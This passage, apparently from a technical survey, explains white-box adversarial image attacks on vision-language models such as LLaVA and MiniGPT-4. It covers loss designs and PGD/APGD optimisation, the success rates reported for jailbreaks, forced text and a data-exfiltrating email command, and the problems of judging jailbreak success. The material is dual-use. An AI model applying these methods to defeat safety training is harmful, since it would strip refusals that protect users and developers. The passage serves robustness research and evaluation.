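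Qi and colleagues base their explanation on prompt tuning. A tuned prompt can change a frozen model's behaviour about as much as fine-tuning would, and language models can often learn a task from a few examples. The researchers therefore treat the 66 sentences as examples of a "jailbroken mode". On this account, the image shifts the model towards text like these sentences, and the model extends the pattern to requests the attacker never included.

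Their results fit this account only in part. The image did increase compliance on subjects outside the corpus, such as disinformation. But on the benchmark of toxic text openings, its effect depended strongly on the type of toxicity. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, the share of outputs attacking people's identity, the main subject of the corpus, rose from 2.7% to 17.4%, while the share of sexually explicit outputs rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. If the image puts the model into a harmful mode, that mode still reflects much of the corpus's subject matter.

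### One image for many prompts

Leaving out the prompt is one way to make an image that works with different requests. Bailey and colleagues instead included many prompts and specified what the model should do with each. They define a behaviour $B$ as a rule that gives the desired output $B(q)$ for any prompt $q$. When that output is text, the loss over a set of prompts $C$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{q \in C} \log p(B(q) \mid x, q)$$

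The rule $B$ can simply return the same sentence for every prompt. In another attack, $B(q)$ was a command to email the user's own text to a stranger, so the correct output was different for every prompt. For jailbreaks, the researchers would ideally have set $B(q)$ to the model's answer before RLHF. Since an attacker may not have that earlier version, they used agreeable openings instead.

Adding up the losses favours images that work on every prompt over images that work very well on a few. Suppose one image gives the target a probability of 0.9 with one prompt and 0.001 with another, for a total loss of 7.01, while a second image gives it 0.3 with both prompts, for a total of 2.41. The first image has the higher average probability, but the second has a much lower loss because the logarithm heavily penalises the first image's near-total failure on one prompt.

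The sum covers only the prompts in $C$, but an attacker wants the image to work with others too, so the usual approach, as in ordinary machine learning, is to optimise on a large and varied set. For the fixed-sentence attack, Bailey and colleagues used 52,000 general instructions and tested the image on 1,000 others. At a budget of 32/255, it worked on all 1,000. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, used a much smaller mix of harmless and harmful questions and drew one at random at each step, which approximates the full sum over many steps.

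Wang and colleagues tested images optimised for a single question. They used targets of various lengths and counted an answer as a success only if it matched the target exactly. On InternVL-2.5, an open LVLM, images optimised with the ordinary loss succeeded 92.8% of the time with the original question, 34.1% with rephrasings of it, and 3.5% with unrelated questions. An attacker who wants one image to work across many questions therefore has to set up the optimisation for that purpose.

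### Matching a whole distribution

Some behaviours are hard to specify with example answers. To make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, Bailey and colleagues would have needed many questions with suitably altered answers. It was much easier to write an instruction saying that the tower was now in Rome and let the model infer the consequences. They therefore ran LLaVA with an ordinary image and this instruction before each question, and recorded the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position of the answer. They then optimised the adversarial image so that LLaVA would produce similar probabilities without the instruction.

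Let $p^*_l(v)$ be the recorded probability of token $v$ at position $l$, and $p_l(v)$ the probability in the run with the adversarial image. The loss for one question is

$$-\sum_{l}\sum_{v} p^*_l(v) \log p_l(v)$$

If the recorded distribution puts all its probability on one token at each position, this objective reduces to the loss for a fixed text. Otherwise, the image also has to make the model reproduce the probabilities of the alternative tokens.

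The alternatives matter because the instruction has no visible effect on most answers. Asked for the capital of the United States, the model answers "Washington" whether or not the prompt says that the tower moved, so using that answer alone as the target would provide no information about Rome. But the instruction might raise the probability of "Rome" in that position from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the full distribution includes this change. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier research on training one network to imitate another, which found that full distributions often provide much more information per example than single correct answers.

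Bailey and colleagues also considered making the image's embeddings resemble those of the written instruction. Other researchers had tried this but could not get the two close enough to affect the model's behaviour, because image and text embeddings tend to lie in different regions. Bailey and colleagues got the same result in informal tests. An image can therefore have nearly the same effect as a sentence without resembling it inside the model.

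Imitating a distribution seems to require larger changes to the image than producing a fixed sentence. With no limit on pixel changes, the image produced answers consistent with a tower in Rome on 17 of 20 test questions, compared with 20 of 20 for the written instruction. With a limit of 16/255, the image worked on only 2 of the 20, while the fixed-sentence attack succeeded 99% of the time under the same limit.

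### When the target differs from the goal

An attacker who wants one exact sentence can use that sentence as the target, so a low loss means the model is likely to produce it. In a jailbreak, the target is only a proxy, because the loss measures the probability of an agreeable opening and the attacker wants the answer that should follow. An image could make "Here is a cake recipe" almost certain, but the model could then stop, repeat itself or change the subject. The loss would still be close to zero because it ignores everything after the target.

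Bailey and colleagues found signs of this problem when they raised the limit on the perturbation. Their jailbreaks succeeded on 92% of test requests at 8/255 and 16/255, on 90% at 32/255, and on only 64% with no limit. Every image allowed at 32/255 is also allowed with no limit, so a shortage of good images can't explain the drop. In the failed answers, the model reproduced the target's agreeable opening exactly but did not answer the request, and the researchers suspected that the images had overfitted to the target's wording.

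The other attacks support this explanation. The fixed-sentence and email attacks both reached 100% with no limit, so the extra freedom reduced success only where the target was a proxy. Extreme images might also disrupt the model's ability to write a useful answer, which would matter for a jailbreak but hardly at all for a sentence the model only has to repeat.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised images to make four models begin every answer with the same short phrase of agreement. In a second version, they drew the target phrase at random from a set at each step, partly to prevent overfitting to one wording. An automatic judge then classified the models' answers to a benchmark of harmful requests as safe or unsafe. For Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model from Microsoft, the share of unsafe answers rose from 20.5% with one phrase to 93.4% with the varied set. On the three other models,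 it rose by 17 to 44 percentage points.

In the same experiments, the researchers also placed the phrase at the start of Phi's answers without using an adversarial image, and 40.1% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.9% without any attack. This was also about twice the rate for the image optimised to produce that phrase. On Phi, the image apparently made the phrase more likely but a harmful continuation less likely. On Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen2-VL, however, the single-phrase image produced unsafe answers much more often than the phrase alone.

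The size of the improvement from varied targets is less certain than its direction. The judge saw only the model's answer, not the request. Rahmatullaev and colleagues describe the targets as affirmative phrases in one place and as malicious answers in another. If some of the targets sound unsafe on their own, the judge may have counted answers as unsafe when they did little more than repeat the targets.

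### Changing the loss itself

Even with a varied set of targets, the loss falls only for the exact wordings in the set. In the weather example, if an image moves probability from "sunny" to "snowy", the answer gets closer to what the attacker wants, but the loss for "snowing" doesn't fall. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cross-entropy with a loss based on similarity of meaning. At each position, the method averages the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities, and compares the direction of this average with the vectors of the target's words. A shift towards "snowy" moves the average closer to "snowing", so the loss falls.

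Cui and colleagues also compare each position with later words of the target, so that the loss is lower if the model would reach the right idea in a different order. When the weights on these later words were fixed, the optimisation could lower the loss but lead to answers that neither refused nor addressed the request. They fixed this by giving more weight to the words that most resembled the model's current prediction. They regard the smoother loss as crucial for images that work on other models, although their method also restricts the kinds of patterns the image can contain. An average vector can also point in roughly the right direction when the model has spread its probability over several loosely related words, so a low loss is weaker evidence of the exact text the model will write.

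Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and added a term based on the model's attention. When a language model generates a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token, including the image embeddings. With images optimised using the ordinary loss, they noticed that some parts of the model gradually came to draw more on the image than on the question. This pattern persisted with a new question if the image still worked, and broke down if the image failed. The added term penalises the image whenever the average attention to the image embeddings is not sufficiently larger than the average attention to the text.

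With the attention term, success on unrelated questions rose from 3.5% to 95.7% on InternVL-2.5. The full method also adds more questions to the optimisation and takes smaller steps as it goes on, so Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on one target, a polite refusal. The full method worked on 99.6% of unrelated questions. Removing the added questions reduced this only to 96.0%, but removing the attention term reduced it to 14.0%. The attention pattern was at first only a correlation, and this test is good evidence that enforcing it helps. The test doesn't show that the term would beat a sum over tens of thousands of prompts, which is how Bailey and colleagues made their images universal.

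*JaiLIP* (2025) keeps the image close to the original with a penalty instead of a perturbation budget. The attacker minimises the sum of the loss for harmful output and the mean squared difference between the two images. This penalty sets no maximum change for any one pixel, so the attacker can change a few pixels by a large amount if that lowers the loss for harmful output enough to offset the penalty.

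## How projected gradient descent changes the image

The gradient shows which way to move each pixel value, but the attacker chooses how far. PGD moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. It then pulls back any value that has gone past the limits, computes a new gradient and repeats.

### The update rule

The standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to raise an image classifier's loss on the correct label, so they added each step to the image. An attacker who wants to make a target text more likely subtracts it:

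$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t)$ is the gradient of the loss at that image, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with 1 and each negative number with −1. $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed set with the nearest image inside it.

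With a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the allowed set contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Values must also stay between 0 and 1, because a computer can't store a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, combined both limits in one clipping formula. If $x_i$ is the original value of a pixel and $z_i$ its value after a step, the projection sets it to

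$$\min\left(1,\; x_i + \epsilon,\; \max\left(0,\; x_i - \epsilon,\; z_i\right)\right)$$

If a pixel has a value of 250 on the 0 to 255 scale and the budget is 16 levels, its allowed range is 234 to 255. The attacker can darken the pixel by the full 16 levels but brighten it by only 5. The limits are always measured from the original image, so even a thousand steps can't change a pixel by more than the budget.

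Mądry and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient, discarding its size, because this makes the step size simpler to choose. The gradient tends to shrink as the target tokens become more probable, so steps in proportion to it would shrink too, while signed steps always have the same length.

Using only the gradient's sign also suits a per-pixel limit. Every pixel value can change by the same maximum amount, so if the loss were linear, the attacker would do best to change every value by that maximum. Steps proportional to the gradient would quickly push a few influential pixels to the limit and barely move the others.

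### An example with two pixels

Suppose a model looks at an image with only two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and answers either "dog" or "cat". The attacker wants "cat". The model's score for "cat", called a logit, is

$$z = 3a - 2b - 1.5$$

and with two possible answers the softmax turns it into the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both pixels start at 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04. Raising $a$ makes "cat" more likely and raising $b$ makes it less likely, so each step brightens $a$ and darkens $b$.

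| Step | $a$ | $b$ | Logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.8 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.6 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

The third step would have taken the pixels to 0.62 and 0.38 and the probability to 0.401. Both pixel values lie outside the budget, so the projection cuts them back to 0.60 and 0.40. Any further step ends at the same values, so the attack can make no more progress within this budget, and the model still assigns "dog" a higher probability.

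### Why 150,528 pixel values are easier to attack than two

The two pixels had large weights, 3 and −2, yet the attack moved the logit by only 0.5. An ordinary image makes up for much smaller weights with numbers, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' toy model. Suppose each of its 150,528 values has a weight of just 0.001 or −0.001, and the logit starts at −5, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.007. With a budget of 16/255, or about 0.063, the attacker can move the logit by 0.00006 through any one value. If every value has room to move by the full budget, the total is

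$$0.001 \times \frac{16}{255} \times 150{,}528 \approx 9.4$$

The logit rises to about 4.4 and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.988. A budget of 4/255 would raise the probability to only 0.067, and a budget of 8/255 would raise it to 0.43.

If the attacker moved each value by 16/255 in a random direction, the logit would typically shift by only about 0.02.

Real models are not linear, so a pixel's effective weight changes during the attack, and the calculation can't predict how a given perturbation budget will affect LLaVA.

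### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget at once. In both linear examples it would give the same result as PGD, because the weights never change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the method finds exactly the worst image within the budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

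On deep networks, a single step gains little from a larger budget. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports that a single step produced error rates between 63% and 69% on a large photograph benchmark for all budgets from 2 to 32 levels, so a budget 16 times larger raised the error rate by at most six percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues found that repeated steps worked better than a single step on the Inception v3 classifier at budgets below 48 levels, and that they made finer changes that left the picture recognisable.

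Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of extra steps on a classifier they had trained to resist attacks. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered small photographs correctly. With a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with the single-step attack alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least ten points.

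*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) helps to explain the difference. Many image classifiers consist of linear pieces joined at boundaries, so the gradient stays the same within a piece and changes when the image crosses into another. The researchers found that a photograph and its single-step adversarial copy lay on different pieces, with significantly more boundaries in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. They conclude that this falsifies Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. It rules out the strict version, in which the network is linear all the way from the photograph to the copy, but a looser version could survive because the slope might change only slightly at each boundary. The gradient therefore goes out of date soonest in the direction the attacker is moving, which is a good reason to recompute it after every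 small step.

### Adapting the step size

A fixed step size also causes problems. Suppose the best value for a pixel is 0.56 and the attack starts at 0.50 with steps of 0.04. The pixel goes to 0.54, then 0.58, and keeps alternating between those two values. A much smaller step would get closer to 0.56, but the attack would take longer and explore less of the allowed set.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. At set points during the run, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then.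 After halving, it returns to the best image so far and searches more closely around it.

Each APGD step also carries over part of the previous movement, which steadies the large early steps. The checks come at fixed fractions of the run, so a longer run explores for more steps before it narrows the search. The user chooses only the number of steps, and each step requires one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary PGD.

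Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Using the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the classifiers, but the average gain was small. APGD reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 54.00%, while the fixed-step version that was most often the best of the six reduced it to 54.84%. A well-chosen fixed step is therefore nearly as good, and APGD's main advantage is that nobody has to search for a step size for each new model.

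### Different limits on the image

An attacker can replace the per-pixel budget with another constraint by changing the projection.

| Constraint | What the projection does | Attacker it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel budget | Brings each value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original | A third party whose image has to pass for an ordinary photograph |
| Euclidean distance | Shrinks the whole change until its total length is within a limit | A third party who can hide larger changes in a few pixels |
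| Patch | Restores every pixel outside a chosen area | A third party who controls part of a screen or web page |
| None | Only keeps values between black and white | A user who uploads the image themselves |

All four also keep pixel values within the legal range.

A budget of 4/255 lets a stored pixel value of 120 become anything from 116 to 124, and a budget of 16/255 lets it become anything from 104 to 136. These are changes of up to 1.6% and 6.3% of the full range. Kurakin and colleagues limited changes to 16/255 in most of their experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

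Changes within a small budget can still contain meaning that a person could find by looking closely. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, wrote faint instructions across evenly coloured parts of pet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels. In one example the lettering is very hard to notice, but LLaVA-Next-72B followed it and named the wrong breed of dog. Zhu computed no gradients for this attack. The budget limits only the size of the change, so it allows a written sentence as well as a computed pattern.

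The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. Changing all 150,528 values by 16/255 gives a distance of about 24.3. The attacker could instead spend the same distance on turning 592 values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest alone. Under this constraint, the attacker usually divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking its sign, so influential pixels move further than unimportant ones.

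Researchers can also use Euclidean distance to measure an attack after it has finished. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and set a budget too large to constrain the attack. For LLaVA, the images moved an average distance of 0.86. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the change was spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, each value moved by about half a brightness level. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded and did not search for the smallest change, so smaller changes may have been enough.

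A patch limits where the attacker can make changes but not how large they are. In the linear example, suppose every pixel starts at mid-grey and the attacker controls a 56-by-56-pixel square, one-sixteenth of the image. The square contains 9,408 values, and each can move by 0.5, so the attacker can shift the logit by 4.7. This is as much as a budget of 8/255 allows over the whole image.

An attacker who doesn't know where the patch will appear needs one that works in many positions. When Bailey and colleagues optimised patches that moved around the image, many of the results contained legible words from the text they wanted the model to produce, such as "download". The optimisation produced these words without anyone drawing them. The researchers suggest that a moving patch can't exploit details of how the model processes one particular location, so the optimisation has to use features that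 mean the same thing everywhere. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why a gradient attack produced something close to Zhu's written instructions.

If there is no limit on how much the image can change, the attacker doesn't need to start from a photograph. Qi and colleagues started their unconstrained attacks from random noise and their constrained attacks from a picture of a panda.

### How the optimisation fails

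PGD sometimes fails to find an adversarial image even when one exists. It can stop at a local optimum, where every small change to the image raises the loss, even though an image further away has a lower loss. Researchers usually reduce this risk by repeating the attack from several random starting points within the budget and keeping the best result.

Local optima hindered PGD less than Mądry and colleagues had expected. For each of ten test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at adversarial images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better ones. But they studied small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, and large vision-language models may behave differently. Even on digits, more searching made the attack somewhat stronger. A classifier trained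 to resist attacks had an accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 starting points.

Too few steps can also make an attack fail. After two steps in the two-pixel example, the probability of "cat" was 0.354, although the budget allowed 0.378. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step, so they needed at least 16 steps to use a budget of 16 levels. Making a model write a chosen sentence can take far more steps than spoiling a correct answer. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan used 100 steps of APGD to spoil LLaVA's answers, but 10,000 to make it produce captions they had chosen. On very large models, the attack may need too much computing power to run. Zhu judged this to be true of computing gradients for the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Next, and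 optimised images on a 7-billion-parameter model instead. The results don't show how well the larger model would withstand PGD on its own gradients.

Gradients can be noisy or inexact. An attacker who wants one image to work with many prompts usually computes each gradient from only a few of them. Suppose that brightening a pixel helps slightly on average, but helps a lot with some prompts and hurts a lot with others. The gradient's sign then depends mostly on which prompts the program drew, and the program changes the pixel by a full step either way. Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise but requires more computation per step. Errors can also come from the attacker's copy of the model. Zhu had to rewrite LLaVA-Next's image preprocessing because the original code did not allow backpropagation, and warned that small differences might remain.

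An attacker who only wants the model to answer wrongly tries to raise the loss on the correct answer. If the model gives that answer a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD doesn't move the pixels. Croce and Hein found a classifier whose gradient was almost entirely zeros. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided all its output scores by a constant. Dividing the scores can't change which label scores highest, so the classifier was no weaker than before, but PGD could now find images that fooled it. An attack that makes an unlikely target text more probable mostly avoids this problem, because the loss has a large gradient when the target's probability is low, though some defences hide gradients in other ways.

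### Reading a failed attack

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, since anyone can give it the image and check the answer. A failed attack, like the failed text attacks on Vicuna, is ambiguous because the search may have missed an image that works. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers with a combination of APGD and two other kinds of attack. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points lower than originally reported. The classifiers had not changed, so the difference came from the attacks.

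Malik and colleagues found the same problem in a large vision-language model. They fitted LLaVA-1.5 with FARE, a vision encoder trained to resist adversarial images, and scored its photograph captions by their similarity to human-written ones. The score was 108.69 on ordinary photographs and 48.55 after an APGD attack with a budget of 8/255. A stronger attack with the same budget reduced it to 17.91. Both attacks used APGD, so the optimiser alone can't explain the further drop. The stronger attack tried several reference captions instead of one, and used more precise arithmetic to attack again the images that had resisted the first attempt.

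Their results also contain a small sign that the attack's search was incomplete. With its usual encoder, LLaVA answered 6.20% of questions about text in images correctly under a budget of 4/255, but 6.52% under 8/255. A perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, because it could reuse every image it had found with the smaller one. The stronger attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero.

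Mądry and colleagues give a more extreme example. An earlier paper had reported that a classifier kept 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier can't tell them apart. The reported accuracy was therefore far too high, and the single-step attack used to measure it had missed images that an attacker could have made without computing a gradient. Researchers have no such easy check for jailbreaks, because a grey square doesn't make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If PGD fails to find a jailbreak, even with no limit on how much the pixels can change, researchers can't use a known solution to show that the search was at fault.

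## What the experiments found on the attacked models

White-box attacks on models with continuous image embeddings can almost always make the model output a particular text and can usually jailbreak it. Published success rates are hard to compare because researchers judge success in different ways.

### Forcing a model to write chosen text

Success is easiest to judge when the attacker wants specific words. Carlini and colleagues paired toxic phrases from earlier research with questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They optimised images to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase, and counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the output. The attack worked every time on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. LLaMA Adapter brings in image information through learned prompts inside the language model, so the weakness isn't limited to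 the design that MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA share.

The models differed in how far the image had to move from its starting noise. The average Euclidean distance was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The other models' distances were only 2.9 to 4.5 times LLaVA's, although Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others. They also write that the distance varied little between prompts, but they report a spread of 2.12 around the average of 2.71 for one version of MiniGPT-4. The experiment doesn't show why LLaVA needed the smallest change. Its language model receives eight times as many image embeddings as MiniGPT-4's and was trained further on images, and either difference might matter.

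Bailey and colleagues set a stricter test for LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. In the fixed-sentence attack, the whole output had to match the target exactly, because a garbled web address would be useless to the attacker. In the email attack, the output had to be a valid command that contained all of the user's text. The table also gives their jailbreak results, which they judged differently.

| Perturbation budget | Fixed sentence | Email command | Jailbreak |
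|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |

All three attacks almost always fail at a budget of 2/255 and mostly succeed at 4/255. The linear example with 150,528 pixel values would predict this kind of jump, because the softmax turns a steady rise in a token's score into a sudden rise in its probability. The zero success rates at the smallest budgets are weaker evidence than the successes, because Bailey and colleagues rounded each finished image to stored colour levels, and at a budget of 2/255 each pixel value can take at most five levels. A search that accounted for the rounding might have found a working image.

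Patches were harder to use, especially when the model also had to copy the user's text. A 60-by-60-pixel square in a fixed position, covering about 7% of the image, produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4%. With a 100-by-100-pixel square, the email attack reached 92%. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image to produce the sentence reliably. The email attack never worked at that size, and succeeded only 36% of the time when the square covered four-fifths of the image. An attacker who controls one advertisement on a web page could therefore get this model to recommend a link much more easily than to leak a user's message.

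### Getting answers to forbidden requests

Bailey and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests that they had not used in the optimisation. They read the answers themselves and counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable" effort to fulfil the request. With an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model complied with four of the 100 requests. The researchers suspected that training LLaVA on images had undone some of LLaMA-2's safety training.

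They conclude that the attack raised the jailbreak rate under every budget. This is doubtful for the two smallest budgets, where the model complied with ten and eight requests instead of four, because differences of this size could easily be chance. The increase at 8/255 is too large to be plausibly chance. The text attack GCG succeeded 82% of the time on the same task, but it made the model produce the fixed sentence only 13.5% of the time, so the image attack's advantage over GCG was much smaller for jailbreaks than for the fixed sentence.

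*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) found that images optimised on many harmful requests together worked better than images optimised for a single request. They worked even better on 100 new requests than on the requests used to make them. In white-box tests on MiniGPT-v2 and on a MiniGPT-4 built with LLaMA-2, success rates ranged from 77% to 93%. The paper's explanation is that harmful requests are closely related. Optimising on several at once may also keep the image from fitting the wording of any one target too closely, which was the suspected cause of Bailey and colleagues' poor result with no limit.

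Qi and colleagues also judged answers by hand, but their model, MiniGPT-4, refused much less even before the attack. They wrote 40 requests in four categories, sampled ten answers to each, and counted an answer as a success if it contained the requested harmful content. The table shows the share of successful answers.

| Image | Attacks on identity | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
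|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

With an ordinary image (top row), MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to about half of the requests for disinformation and for help with violence and crime. The adversarial image weakened safety training that was already unreliable, whereas Bailey and colleagues' image worked on a model that otherwise refused 96% of the time.

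In the last two categories, the image at 32/255 succeeded more often than both images with larger budgets, probably partly because there were so few requests. The percentages almost exactly fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests. If that split is right, the last column rests on three requests and 30 answers per image, and the fall from 73.3% to 53.3% is a fall from 22 answers to 16. The overall success rate would be about 40% with the ordinary image, 67% at 16/255, 78% at 32/255, 79% at 64/255 and 82% with no limit. It would therefore have risen with each larger budget, but only slightly beyond 32/255.

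### What toxicity classifiers measured

Reading answers by hand limits the size of a test, so Qi and colleagues also ran the benchmark of 1,225 text openings on three models. Two automatic classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, gave each continuation a score between 0 and 1 for each of six kinds of toxicity. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. They ran the test three times, and these are the averages from Perspective API:

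| Model | Ordinary image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2 | 9.2% | 30.3% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 50.6% |

LLaVA's language model had the most thorough safety training of the three, and LLaVA produced toxic text least often when given an ordinary image. But an optimised image increased its rate of toxic output the most, by 43 percentage points. RLHF on text had made toxic output rarer, but it had not made the model resistant to the attack.

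On InstructBLIP, the tightest budget gave the highest rate, although the differences between budgets are about as large as the variation between runs. There is no strong reason to expect the rate to rise steadily with the budget. The optimisation made 66 particular sentences more probable, which need not raise the rate, because the classifiers scored continuations of unrelated text. The images with no limit also started from random noise instead of the panda photograph, so the last column differs from the others in more than budget.

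The two classifiers show an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. For MiniGPT-4 with the 64/255 image, Perspective API marked 12.2% of the continuations as severely toxic, while Detoxify marked 5.4%. Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 1,000 requests from an existing dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and scored the responses with three more automatic raters. With the 32/255 image, an OpenAI moderation service flagged 24.7% of the responses, a classifier called ToxiGen flagged 26.1%, and a model trained to predict which answers people prefer gave 56.5% a low rating. With an ordinary image, the figures were 9.4%, 7.8% and 36.3%.

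These raters scored the same responses, so their disagreement comes entirely from how they judge. The preference model may have disliked some answers because they were unhelpful or badly written, which would raise its figures for both images. Qi and colleagues warn that the automatic tools also miss a lot of harmful content, and that ToxiGen does so especially in long texts. All three raters found that the adversarial image made the responses worse and ranked the 32/255 image as the strongest, and this agreement is more informative than any single percentage.

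### Toxic text that doesn't answer the request

*White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that images like Qi and colleagues', which are optimised to elicit a set of hateful sentences, make a model worse at following instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for malicious software and the model responds with a rant about humans as carriers of a deadly virus. A toxicity classifier would probably flag this answer, even though it doesn't provide the software.

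Images optimised for an agreeable opening can fail in the opposite way, by producing that opening followed by a safe answer. In a second example, a user asks for a message encouraging self-harm. The model starts as if complying, then tells the reader that people care about them and that help is available. A check of the opening words would count this answer as a jailbreak, even though the model's safety training shaped the rest.

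Wang, Ji and colleagues tried to prevent both failures by combining the two kinds of target. They first optimised an image with Qi and colleagues' 66 sentences as the target and no text input. To make agreeable openings more probable, they then jointly optimised the image with PGD and a string of tokens added to the user's request with GCG. The combination jailbroke MiniGPT-4 with a reported success rate of 96%.

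The 96% reflects the combined effect of the image and the added text. The text also makes the attack easier to notice. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) points out that filtering out improbable text has reduced GCG's success rate to zero, and that this also undermines the joint attack. Such a filter would not detect an adversarial image used without the added text.

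### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The success rates of 100% from Carlini and colleagues, 96% from Wang, Ji and colleagues and 92% from Bailey and colleagues should not be ranked against each other, because the same answer can count as a success in one study and a failure in another. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for cake recipes, and an attacker tests four images. One judge looks for the words "Here is a cake recipe", another runs a toxicity classifier, a third reads the answer to see whether the model tried to help, and a fourth, a baker, follows the instructions.

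| Answer | Word match | Toxicity classifier | Reader | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a cake recipe. Sorry, I can't share it." | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| "Here is a cake recipe: stir flour into cold water and wait." | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |
| A stream of insults about bakers | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
| A good recipe that starts with the ingredients | Failure | Failure | Success | Success |

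A word match is enough to judge whether Carlini and colleagues met their main goal, which was to make the model produce particular words. A classifier is reasonable if the worry is a public chatbot that insults its users. Neither method shows whether a jailbreak gives a malicious user useful help.

Even a careful human reader may count an incompetent answer as a successful attack. When Carlini and colleagues asked a model how to get away with a serious crime, it refused until they added an adversarial image. They describe the advice it then gave as rather poor and suggest that a more capable model would give more actionable help. Bailey and colleagues' standard, "reasonable effort", also describes what the model tried to do. The results show that images can remove refusals, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the answers were.

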